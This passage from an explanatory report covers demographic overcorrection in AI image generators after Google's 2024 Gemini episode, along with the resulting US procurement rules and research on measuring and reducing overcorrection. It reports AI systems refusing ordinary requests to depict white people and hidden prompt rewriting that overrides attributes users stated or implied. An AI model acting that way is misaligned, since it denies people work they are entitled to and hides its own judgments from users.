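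A crude rule is enough to explain the soldiers, because software that adds ethnicities at random will often leave white people out of a set of four, as the arithmetic above shows, even if nobody meant to exclude them. The refusals are harder to explain this way. Google may have trained the model to avoid racist content, and the model may have learned to associate requests for white people with such content more than requests for Black people. This is a guess, but it would not require anyone at Google to have wanted the result. Even so, deciding which requests count as harmful involves political and moral judgment, and Google made those decisions out of users' sight. Fortune (2024) reports that the pollster Nate Silver saw Gemini as a warning about giving a handful of engineers so much power, and his concern applies whatever their motives were.

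### People return to Gemini

Pichai had spoken of a few weeks, but Google took six months to bring back pictures of people. They returned in late August 2024, when Gemini moved to Imagen 3, as Google announced in *New in Gemini*. Paying customers who used English got the feature first. According to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*, the new version would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals, children, or gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google attributed the improvement to technical changes, better evaluation sets, clearer product principles and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail, 9to5Google reports. Researchers also began to build tests of whether a model varies the people it draws only when the prompt leaves room for it.

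Prompt rewriting itself survived the controversy, although the aim OpenAI now gives for it is better performance, not more varied people.

### From Gemini to federal purchasing rules

The episode also influenced US policy. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening examples include a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements. The order names no company, but both examples match the reports about Gemini.

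The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", includes historical accuracy. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology.

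The exception for visible judgments would make a disclosed diversity instruction easier to defend than a hidden one. The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It is less clear how far the order applies to image generation, because it defines the models it covers by their ability to produce text. That definition would seem to include a language model that rewrites image prompts but not the image model that receives them.

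In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to collect basic documentation from vendors, such as system cards and acceptable use policies. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. These rules apply to what the government buys, so they don't stop a company from putting a hidden diversity instruction in the version it offers everyone else.

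## How overcorrection is measured and reduced

The reports about Gemini showed that overcorrection happened but not how often. Researchers have since studied it by adding diversity instructions themselves and comparing pictures generated with and without them.

### Asking openly for variety

The simplest remedy for a skewed default is to ask for variety in the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models and five occupations. The plain prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", stated no gender or race. The second version also asked for a single person, no stereotypes, and to "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". Each model drew ten pictures per version, and human annotators labelled the people in them. The table shows some of the results.

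| Model and occupation | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity request | Asian / Black / white, plain prompt | Asian / Black / white, diversity request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, CEO | 0% | 100% | 10 / 0 / 90% | 50 / 20 / 30% |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 10 / 0 / 90% | 60 / 40 / 0% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 70 / 20 / 10% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 60 / 40 / 0% |
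| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 / 100 / 0% |
| DALL·E 3, CEO | 70% | 100% | 80 / 10 / 10% | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 0% | 43% | 30 / 0 / 70% | 33 / 33 / 33% |

Some of these changes are what a user would want, such as the change in FLUX.1's software engineers, but others replace one uniform set with another. With the plain prompts, 15 of the 25 combinations of model and occupation produced only one gender (eight only men, seven only women). With the diversity request, 13 produced only women and none produced only men. The number of sets without any white people rose from five to 11.

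Ten pictures are too few to show that Grok-2 draws women 100% of the time. If a model drew women 69% of the time, about one in 40 sets of ten pictures would show only women, so Grok-2 may draw some male CEOs even with the request. The samples were sometimes smaller, since a figure like 43% can't come from ten pictures. But a change from no women in ten pictures to ten in ten is far too large to be chance.

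### Why a request about a set fails

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) defines diversity as a property of a set of samples, so a portrait of one person can't be diverse. The sample code that Raza and colleagues published requests one picture at a time from DALL·E 3. When the model draws the fourth CEO, it has no record of the first three, so it can't balance them. The word "diversity" can only affect the person being drawn, probably by making that person more likely to belong to the groups that captions containing the word tend to describe.

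Suppose the request multiplies the odds of drawing a woman by a fixed number *k*:

new odds = *k* × old odds

where the odds are the share of women divided by the share of men. The table shows the effect of two values of *k* on three occupations with different defaults.

| Women without the request | Women when *k* = 9 | Women when *k* = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

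A push that exactly balances the first occupation makes the second lopsided, and one strong enough to raise the first from 10% to 90% women leaves almost no men in the second. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, and Imagen 4's nurses moved in the opposite direction. But the arithmetic shows why no single strength suits every prompt, and it may also explain the mild overshoot when Wan and Chang asked DALL·E 3 to ignore gender in pairs of senior and junior workers.

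Training a model to produce variety runs into the same problem if the training scores each picture separately. If a picture earns one point for each gender it shows, every portrait earns one point, whether the model draws only men or an even mix. Onoda and colleagues instead score a set of *k* pictures by how many of the desired categories appear in it. On average, that number is

Σ [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ]

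where *q* is the share of pictures in a category, the sum covers all the categories, and *k* is now the size of the set. With *k* = 1, the result is always 1. With sets of four, a model that draws 10% women scores 1.34 and one that draws 50% scores 1.88, the highest average it can reach. The training therefore rewards the model for drawing more women up to half, but not beyond.

After a simulation that involved no images, the researchers tested the method on seven colour categories, such as red and blue. Training that scored each picture separately left the colour coverage score almost unchanged (0.236 before, 0.227 after), while training that scored pictures in sets raised it to 0.370. They then trained two models to vary race and gender, using prompts that stated neither. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly even mix, the balance improved by 0.22–0.36 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by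 0.07–0.19 in FLUX.1-dev.

Balance across a collection doesn't guarantee variety within each picture. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, the method with the most even racial mix overall pushed everyone in a picture towards the same group.

### Coin flips and quotas

Another solution is to choose the person's gender before the model starts drawing. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) does this with a virtual coin flip for each picture. Depending on the result, the method steers each step of the drawing process towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. A lookup table determines which prompts get this treatment, and users can edit the table or change the odds, for example from 50/50 to 70/30.

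The researchers tested Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about 150 occupations, using prompts with no stated gender, such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter". Stable Diffusion alone had drawn mostly men for some occupations and mostly women for others. With Fair Diffusion, the median share of women in both groups of occupations was between 46% and 54%, the range the researchers had set as fair. Individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was hard to correct, partly because the word also means a machine.

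A coin flip gives an even split only if the model responds equally well to both outcomes. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) reports results suggesting that the same model does not. The table compares Fair Diffusion with the paper's own method, also called EquiSteer, using 1,000 pictures per occupation and prompts that stated no gender.

| Occupation and less common gender | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With Fair Diffusion | With EquiSteer |
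|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, women | 3% | 45% | 48% |
| Pilot, women | 15% | 74% | 42% |
| Technician, women | 1% | 55% | 38% |
| Fashion designer, men | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| Teacher, men | 22% | 21% | 42% |
| Nurse, men | 1% | 16% | 43% |

Fair Diffusion worked well for CEOs, did too little for nurses and overcorrected for pilots. The pilot result is odd because, even if every attempt to draw a woman succeeded, about 48% of the attempts to draw a man must also have produced women, a higher share than the model produced without steering. The settings used in this comparison may have been unsuitable, but the result shows that steering toward women or men at random with equal odds does not guarantee a balanced set of images.

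Skin tone causes similar trouble. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, compared several methods on 30 occupations with prompts such as "A full-color headshot of a doctor", which state no race. They used Realistic Vision, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion, and sorted the people into light, medium and dark skin. Their error score is

error = Σ (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is the share of pictures in each of the three groups and *q* is the target share, here one third. A perfect match scores 0, and a set in which everyone falls into the same group scores 0.67.

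| Occupations | No correction | EntiGen | Fair Diffusion | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status | 0.179 | 0.305 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Moderate-status | 0.122 | 0.294 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Low-status | 0.087 | 0.535 | 0.170 | 0.039 |
| Average | 0.129 | 0.378 | 0.086 | 0.030 |

EntiGen, which adds fixed wording to the prompt, made the balance worse in every occupation group. Dark-skinned people made up 93% of those shown in low-status occupations and 77% to 78% in the others. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so models respond more strongly to prompts for dark skin. Fair Diffusion made the balance worse in low-status occupations because the model already drew many of those workers with dark skin, and the method increased their share.

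Their own method uses quotas. The user chooses a target, and the software writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among them. For an even split of 30 doctors, it would request ten with light skin, ten with medium and ten with dark. Quotas work better than coin flips for small sets. With coin flips, a set of four people will be all one gender one time in eight, whereas with an even quota the software always requests two of each.

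But a quota turns an open attribute into a stated one, so it has the same problems as stated attributes. If a model draws a man when the prompt says "female", the quota will fail. The added words could also cause spillover into clothing or scenery, which Nizam and Davis acknowledge they did not measure.

Someone also has to choose the target. Nizam and Davis let users pick an even split, real workforce figures that a language model looks up, or a mix of their own. A developer can instead build the target into the model. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a model to draw 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race.

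The choice of standard matters because the same pictures can be overcorrected by one and undercorrected by another. If 30% of the people in an occupation are women, a generator that draws 50% women matches an even split but overstates their real share. Mucher and colleagues used US census figures as their standard and found that Imagen 4 Fast drew 20% too many white people for occupations. It also drew too few Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5%. The prompts did not ask for diversity, so Google's efforts to vary the people in its images had evidently not made this model overcorrect by default.

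### Protecting a gender that the prompt states

These methods are meant for prompts that leave gender or race open. If the software applies them to "a photo of a male nurse", they can override what the user asked for. Gaintseva and colleagues explain that a correction of fixed strength can't suit both kinds of prompt, because one strong enough to overcome a strong default may also replace a stated gender.

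EquiSteer therefore checks at the first drawing step whether the prompt has already settled the person's gender. The researchers had worked out a numerical direction for each gender by comparing prompts with and without the gender word. If *a* is the list of numbers that the text has contributed to one patch of the picture and *s* is the direction for "male", the software leaves the picture alone when

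max ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ > (*m*₁ + *m*₀) / 2

The left side is the strongest match with "male" in any patch. On the right, *m*₁ is the average of that value for prompts that state the gender, and *m*₀ is the average for prompts that don't. The software also runs this check for "female". If neither gender passes the threshold, it removes any gender signal and adds one for a randomly chosen gender.

The researchers tested the parts of EquiSteer separately on eight occupations. The table shows their scores converted into compliance rates, on the assumption that in every occupation most pictures showed the stated gender.

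| Version | Average distance from an even split, no gender stated | Women when the prompt said "female" | Men when it said "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a gender signal | 16.5 points | 98% | 88% |
| Remove the existing signal first | 9.5 points | 89% | 73% |
| Also check the prompt | 5.1 points | 99% | 99.5% |

The second version balanced the open prompts better than the first, but it drew a woman for about a quarter of the prompts that included the word "male". This is direct evidence that a correction for skewed defaults can override a stated attribute. The check almost eliminated the problem, though the model dates from 2022.

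The check makes one decision for the whole picture, so it can't keep a "female doctor" female while varying the gender of the nurse beside her. The eight occupations leave gender open unless a word states it, so the results don't show whether the check would detect that "a medieval pope" implies a man.

### What diversity instructions do to historical groups

The main problem with Gemini's images of soldiers and senators was with attributes that the prompt only implied. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem with a test called DoFaiR, which covers 756 groups of people who took part in historical events. It tests race for 600 of them and gender for the other 156. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then used Wikipedia articles to label who had taken part. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93%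 of the labels correct.

The researchers wrote prompts for the faces of representative people from each group and event, without stating a race or gender. They then added one of two diversity instructions, either a request for people "from diverse racial groups" or a statement that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin colour or race. They adapted the wording for gender.

FairFace labelled the faces, and the main score counts how many of its seven races the picture got right:

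accuracy = (races correctly shown + races correctly absent) / 7

If everyone in the real group was white, a picture of only white people scores 100%. Adding a Black person and an East Asian person lowers the score to 71%, because the picture is still correct about the presence or absence of five of the seven races. A picture of only Black people also scores 71%, since it wrongly includes one race and omits another. Small differences in this score can therefore represent serious errors.

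Without a diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% for race. The table shows its scores with each instruction and with three additions meant to restore accuracy.

| Added to the prompt | "From diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of" race |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Also "think step by step" | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Also facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 60.9% |
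| Also facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Even without an instruction, the average picture showed 1.3 more races than the real group contained, and with one it showed 2.0 to 2.2 more. Some of the original surplus may come from DALL·E 3's own prompt rewriting, and some from FairFace, because a single misread face in a crowd adds a race. These errors affect every row, so they don't easily explain the drop of eight points.

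For gender, accuracy fell from 78.4% to about 70% or 72%. The 72% figure is doubtful because all four of DALL·E 3's scores for that gender instruction match Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The paper also uses this row of scores in its headline claim that diversity instructions increased the divergence from real levels of diversity by 181.66%, which is the average of four percentage increases for DALL·E 3. The two increases for race are 50% and 63%, while the two for gender are above 300%, partly because the starting value was so small.

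Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy for race but did little for gender, so Wan and colleagues' conclusion that it failed is too sweeping. In some of the gender cases, the language model correctly worked out that only men had taken part, then planned to add women because the instruction asked for diversity.

Adding facts from Wikipedia to the image prompt worked best, and raised accuracy above the level without any diversity instruction. A language model read the retrieved articles and picked out the facts about the group's race or gender. The test favours this method, though, because the researchers used the same search process to create the answer key. If the search found a misleading article, the picture and the answer key could contain the same error. Products that search the web before drawing, such as ChatGPT Images 2.0, could use a similar method.

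### Measuring too much and too little variety

DoFaiR tests only groups with a known history, so a model could do well on it by never varying the people it depicts. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, which also penalises too little variety. Each model generates 100 images of each of 60 subjects. Twenty subjects, such as "CEO" and "farmer", leave gender and race open. Another 20, such as "actress" and "pope", have an assigned gender, and the last 20, such as "samurai", have an assigned race.

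The test uses two scores:

precision = correct labels / labels that appear in the pictures

recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

The only correct gender for an actress is female, while both genders are correct for a CEO. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Subject and genders shown | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actress, women only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
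| Actress, women and men | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CEO, men only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| CEO, women and men | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Low precision therefore means too much variety, and low recall means too little. The scores are defined by which labels appear, not how often, so one woman among 100 CEOs is enough for full recall, and one man among 100 actresses halves precision.

The team tested nine models, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, Adobe's Firefly and several versions of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion. Almost all had high precision, meaning they rarely added an inappropriate gender or race, but most had low recall. Firefly overcorrected more than the others, which is consistent with the journalists' 2024 tests, but it also had the highest recall and F1 score. A user who asked for a pope might not consider it the best model, because F1 counts a female pope and an all-male set of CEOs as equally serious errors.

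High precision also does not by itself show that a model can distinguish attributes a prompt implies from those it leaves open. A model that drew a white man for every prompt would have perfect precision for CEOs, popes and Roman legionaries without making that distinction. Precision is evidence of this ability only if the model also varies people when the prompt leaves their attributes open.

Most of the subjects imply an attribute without stating it separately. "Firewoman" comes close to stating a gender, and "medieval European farmer" names a region, but none of the prompts resembles Albergotti's request to Firefly for an old white man. DivBench therefore doesn't measure how often these models override a plainly stated race or gender.

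Some of its labels are also hard to defend. It assigns a race to "Olympic medal winner", although people of every race have won Olympic medals, and a gender to "witch", although courts also convicted men of witchcraft. "Roman legionary" has an assigned race, but Rome recruited soldiers from North Africa and the Middle East as well as Europe. "Suffragette" also has an assigned race, but Sophia Duleep Singh, the daughter of an Indian maharaja, was a prominent suffragette in Britain. The gender of "sumo wrestler" is left open even though professional sumo excludes women, and the team used the same kind of institutional rule to classify popes as men.

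These labels could make accurate variety look like overcorrection, and would count most against models that vary people more. With only 20 subjects in each category, a few bad labels matter. But they probably don't explain the whole gap between Firefly and the others, since most of the labels, such as "nun" and "samurai", are reasonable.

### Rewriting that takes the subject into account

The same team then tried to increase the variety in Stable Diffusion 3.5 without causing overcorrection. Their first method was a simplified Fair Diffusion that steered every picture towards a random gender and race. This increased variety but lowered precision, because it steered pictures of popes in the same way as pictures of CEOs.

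The other two methods first used a language model, Llama 3, to infer which attributes the subject implied. The model filled in the gaps in sentences such as "The face of a pope is that of a … person from … descent". The researchers repeated this several times and used the most common answers. One method then steered only the attributes that these answers left open. The other rewrote the prompt to include a suitable gender and race. Both did better than random steering, and rewriting the prompt had the best precision, recall and F1 score.

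Rewriting probably helped because it stated attributes that the original prompt only implied. For example, an image model that only loosely associates popes with men also receives the word "male". The method still depends on what the language model knows, and DivBench's subjects are mostly famous types of people. An obscure historical group would be harder, and looking up facts could help there.

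A developer can also tailor the rewriting model's instructions to each prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairPro, a method for image generators with a built-in language model. For each request, the language model identifies stereotypes the prompt might evoke, then writes itself new instructions to keep whatever the user stated and vary the rest. With "a female data engineer", it should keep the gender but vary age and ethnicity.

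FairPro reduced the skew in attributes that the prompts left open and barely changed GenEval scores. Qwen-Image scored 0.874 with it and 0.877 without it. In one of the paper's examples, "a male art teacher" remained a man while other features varied. But the measure of skew deliberately leaves out whatever the prompt states, so a good score doesn't prove that FairPro keeps stated attributes.

A newer test suggests that a rewriter needs to be told which stereotype to avoid. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,831 scenes that tended to evoke a stereotype in Qwen-Image. The stereotypes concerned gender, race, age and other attributes such as religion and profession. The prompts in this part of the study did not specify the relevant attribute. For example, Qwen-Image drew a man when given "A mover helping with relocation".

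The researchers asked a language model to rewrite the prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical. They scored the results from 0 to 100, giving credit only to pictures that still matched the original prompt, and more credit to less stereotypical ones.

| Information given to the rewriter | Score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 27.4 |
| Only told to avoid stereotypes | 26.6 |
| Also given the closest stereotype from a database | 30.3 |
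| Also given the exact stereotype | 36.0 |

Without further information, the rewriter described the mover as a professional "dressed in work attire", which does not address gender. When given the stereotype of a male mover, it added "regardless of gender". The database search found the exact stereotype for only 40% of the prompts. When the researchers removed that stereotype from the database to simulate a prompt the database did not cover, the score fell to 26.2. The general instruction failed much like Choi and colleagues' request to avoid "stereotypical styles", which did not reliably add variety within groups.

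Even the gain from 27.4 to 36.0 is uncertain, because the model that rewrote the prompts also judged the pictures. When a different model judged a sample of 297 scenes, it rated the pictures from rewritten prompts as less stereotypical, but the combined score did not improve significantly. Dai and colleagues' rewriter also had a harder task than Llama 3 did in DivBench, because the DivBench software put a definite gender and race into each prompt, whereas "regardless of gender" leaves the choice to the image model.

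These 2026 studies mainly measure how well a method varies attributes that the prompt leaves open. No one seems to have repeated DoFaiR or DivBench on the latest commercial generators, so it is unclear how often those products now overcorrect an attribute that the prompt implies.

*T-DIG* (2026) describes a system that lets users choose which attributes, such as ethnicity or gender, vary across a set of pictures. Someone who wants four pictures of popes could ask for different ages without asking for different genders, so the system would not have to guess which attributes to vary. The paper warns that users could also request variation that produces stereotyped pictures, and the system adds no safety filter.

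## Whether a more specific prompt gives more control

Someone who doesn't want software to infer which attributes to vary can write a more detailed prompt. This often works, but the added detail can also make the result worse, because a more specific prompt doesn't always give more control.

One prompt is more specific than another if it narrows the acceptable outputs further. Every picture that fits "a female surgeon" also fits "a surgeon", but not the other way round, so "a female surgeon" is more specific. Length is a poor guide to how specific a prompt is, since "a nun" specifies more about the person than "a stunning, highly detailed photograph of somebody" does.

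A user has control when the pictures show what the prompt stated (high compliance) and nothing else changes as a side effect (low spillover). *Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026) similarly distinguishes attaching each property to the right subject from leaving out additions that nobody requested. Control is also different from the range of pictures a model can produce. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* that a model limited to a single output would be perfectly easy to steer but of little use.

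Making a prompt more specific about one person can give the user less control over how the model draws another. When Alenichev's team asked Midjourney only for white suffering children in 2023, it drew them as white. Adding a Black African doctor made the request more specific, since far fewer pictures fit it, but Midjourney then drew almost all the children as Black.

### Four premises behind adding detail

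The argument that more detail gives more control has four premises:

1. The added detail states what the user wants.
2. The model registers every detail.
3. The details don't disturb one another.
4. No later instruction overrides them.

If all four held, each new detail would only rule out some unwanted pictures. All four usually hold for a plain portrait of one man or one woman, at least for gender, but each fails on harder prompts.

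Adding a detail to a prompt may not give the user more control if the words have another meaning. For example, Sora applied "Black" and "white" to the color of a couple's shirts instead of their race.

A model may also leave out a detail given in the prompt. When prompted for "monk who is black", DALL·E 3 drew 53 people, of whom only three were clearly Black monks. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) found that language models lose details too. They had eight models simulate answers to American opinion surveys, using prompts that stated one, two or three attributes, such as party, race and religion. Among real respondents, the differences associated with each attribute roughly add up. For example, adding how Black people differ from the average to how Republicans differ gives a good estimate of how Black Republicans differ.

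The models mostly behaved as if the prompt had stated only one attribute. The sum of two attributes' effects matched a group's opinions better than either effect alone in 44.4% of cases for real people, but in 9.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Because of noise, even perfect addition would have scored about 49% for the people and 30% for the model. On a related test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than GPT-4o-mini. A third attribute added almost nothing. The models were especially likely to ignore race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real opinions.

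Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, found that adding attributes can make a model agree less with human raters. They asked five small open models how a person with certain attributes would rate a text, and tried every combination of up to nine attributes. Agreement usually peaked at one to three attributes, if attributes helped at all. For toxicity, Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompt with all eight attributes was never the best for any model.

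The comparison favours short lists somewhat, because the researchers reported only the best result for each number of attributes. Eight attributes can form 28 pairs but only one full set, so pairs had many more chances to produce a high score. This can't fully explain why short lists did better, since sets of four had the most chances (70) and were not usually the best.

Details can also interfere with one another, as when "African" turned a fancy house into a hut. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) measured a similar effect by giving three image models prompts that stated one of six skin tones but no race, and varied the hair, clothes, lighting and background. FLUX.1-dev produced the requested pale skin in 33 of the 40 pictures whose prompts also mentioned snow or night, but in only 16 of the other 160. Braided hair tended to make the skin darker. A user could apparently get pale skin by asking for snow,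 but might not want snow in the picture.

Finally, a rule applied after the user writes the prompt can override it, and adding detail to the prompt does little to prevent this. For example, the version of EquiSteer that didn't check the prompt drew women for some prompts that said "male". Firefly's trouble with an old white man may have had a similar cause.

### How small errors add up

Even if all the details are clear and none of them conflict, a long list is harder to satisfy than a short one. Take a request for "a smiling elderly Korean woman in a lab coat", which has five details: expression, age, ethnicity, gender and clothing. If a model gets each detail right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a picture satisfies all *K* details is

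*p*ᴷ

A model that gets any single detail right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) would get all five details (*K* = 5) right in only 59% of pictures.

*CoBind* (2026) warns that real errors are not independent. The share of completely correct pictures would be 90% if every faulty picture had all five details wrong, and 50% if every faulty picture had exactly one wrong. The true share must lie between the two as long as each detail is still correct 90% of the time, but details that conflict can lower that rate.

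A user can also generate several pictures and choose one. With a 59% success rate, a set of four will contain at least one correct picture about 97% of the time. This helps only if the errors are random, which Midjourney's evidently were not.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how compliance falls as details accumulate. Its 800 prompts, such as "a blue sheep playing with three pigs", contain three to ten details each. Human annotators judged the pictures, and a picture counted as correct only if every detail was right. The paper also tested longer versions of the prompts, rewritten by GPT-4o. The last column of the table applies the formula above to an equal mix of prompts with three to ten details, assuming that every detail is equally difficult.

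| Model and prompt | Single details correct | Whole prompts correct | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 67.0% | 15.3% | 11% |
| FLUX.1-dev, rewritten | 80.4% | 29.5% | 27% |
| Qwen-Image, original | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30% |
| Qwen-Image, rewritten | 85.3% | 35.8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, original | 84.4% | 31.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, rewritten | 84.4% | 32.3% | 36% |

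The simple formula comes within five percentage points every time. Models did worst on counts, positions and actions, and better on attributes such as colour. A prompt for one person with a stated gender and age should therefore be easier than most of these.

The study also found that the original GenEval's automatic scoring has become too strict for newer models. Qwen-Image scored 81.4% overall with automatic scoring but 92.4% with human raters, so the GenEval binding scores given earlier for newer models are probably too low.

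*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested newer commercial models on scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt gave the number of objects and one, three or six rules, such as "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it." Gemini-3-Pro-Image met every requirement in the prompt in 85% of pictures with one rule, 48% with three and 20% with six. GPT-Image-2 did so in 58% with one rule, 20% with three and none with six.

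For Gemini, the formula predicts 61% with three rules and 38% with six, so the actual decline was steeper. Some of the gap may be chance, since there were only 25 prompts at each of these levels, and the longer prompts may also have contained more of the difficult rules. The researchers ran both models at cheaper settings, and many of GPT-Image-2's failures were miscounts. When they ignored the total number of objects, its score with one rule rose from 58% to 83%. These results are good evidence that models from late 2025 and 2026 fail more often as rules are added, but they don't show how often such a model would draw the elderly Korean woman incorrectly.

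### What detail does to the rest of the picture

Even when a model produces everything a detailed prompt asks for, the added detail can also change features the user never mentioned, which limits the user's control. In *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words. They compared the pictures from each full prompt with those from its first sentence and its first three sentences. Longer prompts gave less varied pictures in every model they tested. Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because a prompt that specifies a silk gown rules out every picture without one. But hairstyles and backgrounds also became more alike when the prompt didn't mention them.

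Here, ordinary description causes the same spillover that a demographic word does. This matters little to someone who wants one picture, but a lot to someone who wants 20 different Korean women in lab coats and writes a long prompt to get the coat right.

Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, found that variety falls as prompts get longer but then levels off, at around 30 words in most of the Stable Diffusion versions they tested. They suggest that the models may no longer be able to follow everything the prompt adds. Their compliance measure supports this. It breaks a prompt into separate questions and scores the share for which the picture matches the prompt, and that share also fell with length. Having more details to get right can't explain the drop by itself, because the share would stay the same if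 each detail kept the same chance of success.

Very short prompts also have problems, so a prompt of moderate length is probably best. In the same study, image quality rose with prompt length at first and declined only later. In a toy experiment that used points instead of pictures, a model was trained only on specific labels such as "white cat" and "black cat". When given just "cat" at a typical guidance setting, it produced points between the two groups instead of a mixture of both. Modern image models train partly on long, detailed captions, so a very short prompt may be unlike most of what they have learned from.

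### Stating the attribute more clearly

The easiest remedy is to state the attribute more clearly, put it early and cut details that compete with it. Moving "female" from the end of the prompt to the beginning raised the number of female Korean soldiers in 50 Stable Diffusion pictures from 0 to 42. Stating an attribute that the subject only implies also seems to help, as it did on DivBench.

Clearer wording can't help much, though, when the model already had enough information. Abraham and colleagues wrote a longer version of every prompt that spelled out exactly which objects each rule covered. The longer prompts were no more specific, because exactly the same pictures satisfied both versions. With one rule, GPT-Image-2 improved only from 58% to 61%, and the other models hardly changed. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also saw no difference when they explicitly told a language model, GPT-4o-mini,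 to combine both of a persona's attributes. For personas, a name sometimes works better than a clearer label.

Vafa and colleagues tested how much rewording a prompt helps people get the image they want. They generated pictures with ten image models, then asked people to recreate each picture by prompting the model that had made it. Each person had five attempts. Because the model had already produced the target picture, a failure had to come from the prompt or from the way the model responded to it.

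Raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the results. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Software that reworded the first prompt without access to the target achieved more than half the improvement that people did, so much of the benefit came from trying again. In 62% of cases, raters also thought the final prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model had made from it, so the users' words were often good enough and the model didn't follow them.

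Reproducing a whole picture is much harder than getting one person's gender right, so these figures understate how well rewording works for a single attribute. They do suggest that after a few failed attempts, rewording the prompt again is unlikely to help. Raising the guidance scale instead is risky because it can also strengthen stereotypes.

### Describing features instead of naming a group

A user can also replace the label with visible features, for example by writing "a woman with deep brown skin and braided hair" instead of "a Black woman". This kind of description appeared to reduce unwanted changes in Seo's portrait edits. The approach is appealing because a description should add only the features it mentions, rather than everything the model associates with the group.

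Lu's results show that features have associations of their own. The three models drew the requested skin tone in only 56% to 61% of pictures, and unrelated details about hair and scenery changed the tone they drew. Some of these misses were probably close, since neighbouring tones such as "tan" and "medium" are hard to tell apart. Replacing a label with a description also gives the model more details to get right. If it gets each of seven features right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven will be right in only 48% of pictures.

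The more serious objection is that a description can reduce a group to a few traits. Wilson and colleagues stress that skin tones vary widely within every racial group and that no tone belongs to only one of them. They argue that overusing certain tones for a group reinforces ideas about how its members "should" look. A user who always replaces "Black" with the same shade of brown, the same nose and the same hair has written the stereotype into the prompt, and a model that follows the prompt exactly will reproduce it.

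Gender is even harder to describe this way. Without the word "woman", a user would have to rely on long hair, makeup, a dress or the like, the same features that make up an exaggerated picture of a woman.

The choice between a label and a description should depend on who the picture is of. A description makes sense for a particular person, such as a comic character or the subject of a portrait, because that person has a specific nose and skin tone. For an unspecified member of a group, the label is better, since it at least leaves the model free to vary other features. Someone making a set of pictures could keep the label and vary the descriptions, though that takes more work and some knowledge of how much people in the group differ.

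### Letting the user see and overrule the rewriting

Neither remedy works if software changes the prompt afterwards. A product could show users the rewritten prompt and let them reject any part of it. Someone who asked for a German soldier in 1943 and saw the words "South Asian" could delete them before the model generated an image. OpenAI's developers can already see such changes, but seeing a change isn't enough without being able to reject it.

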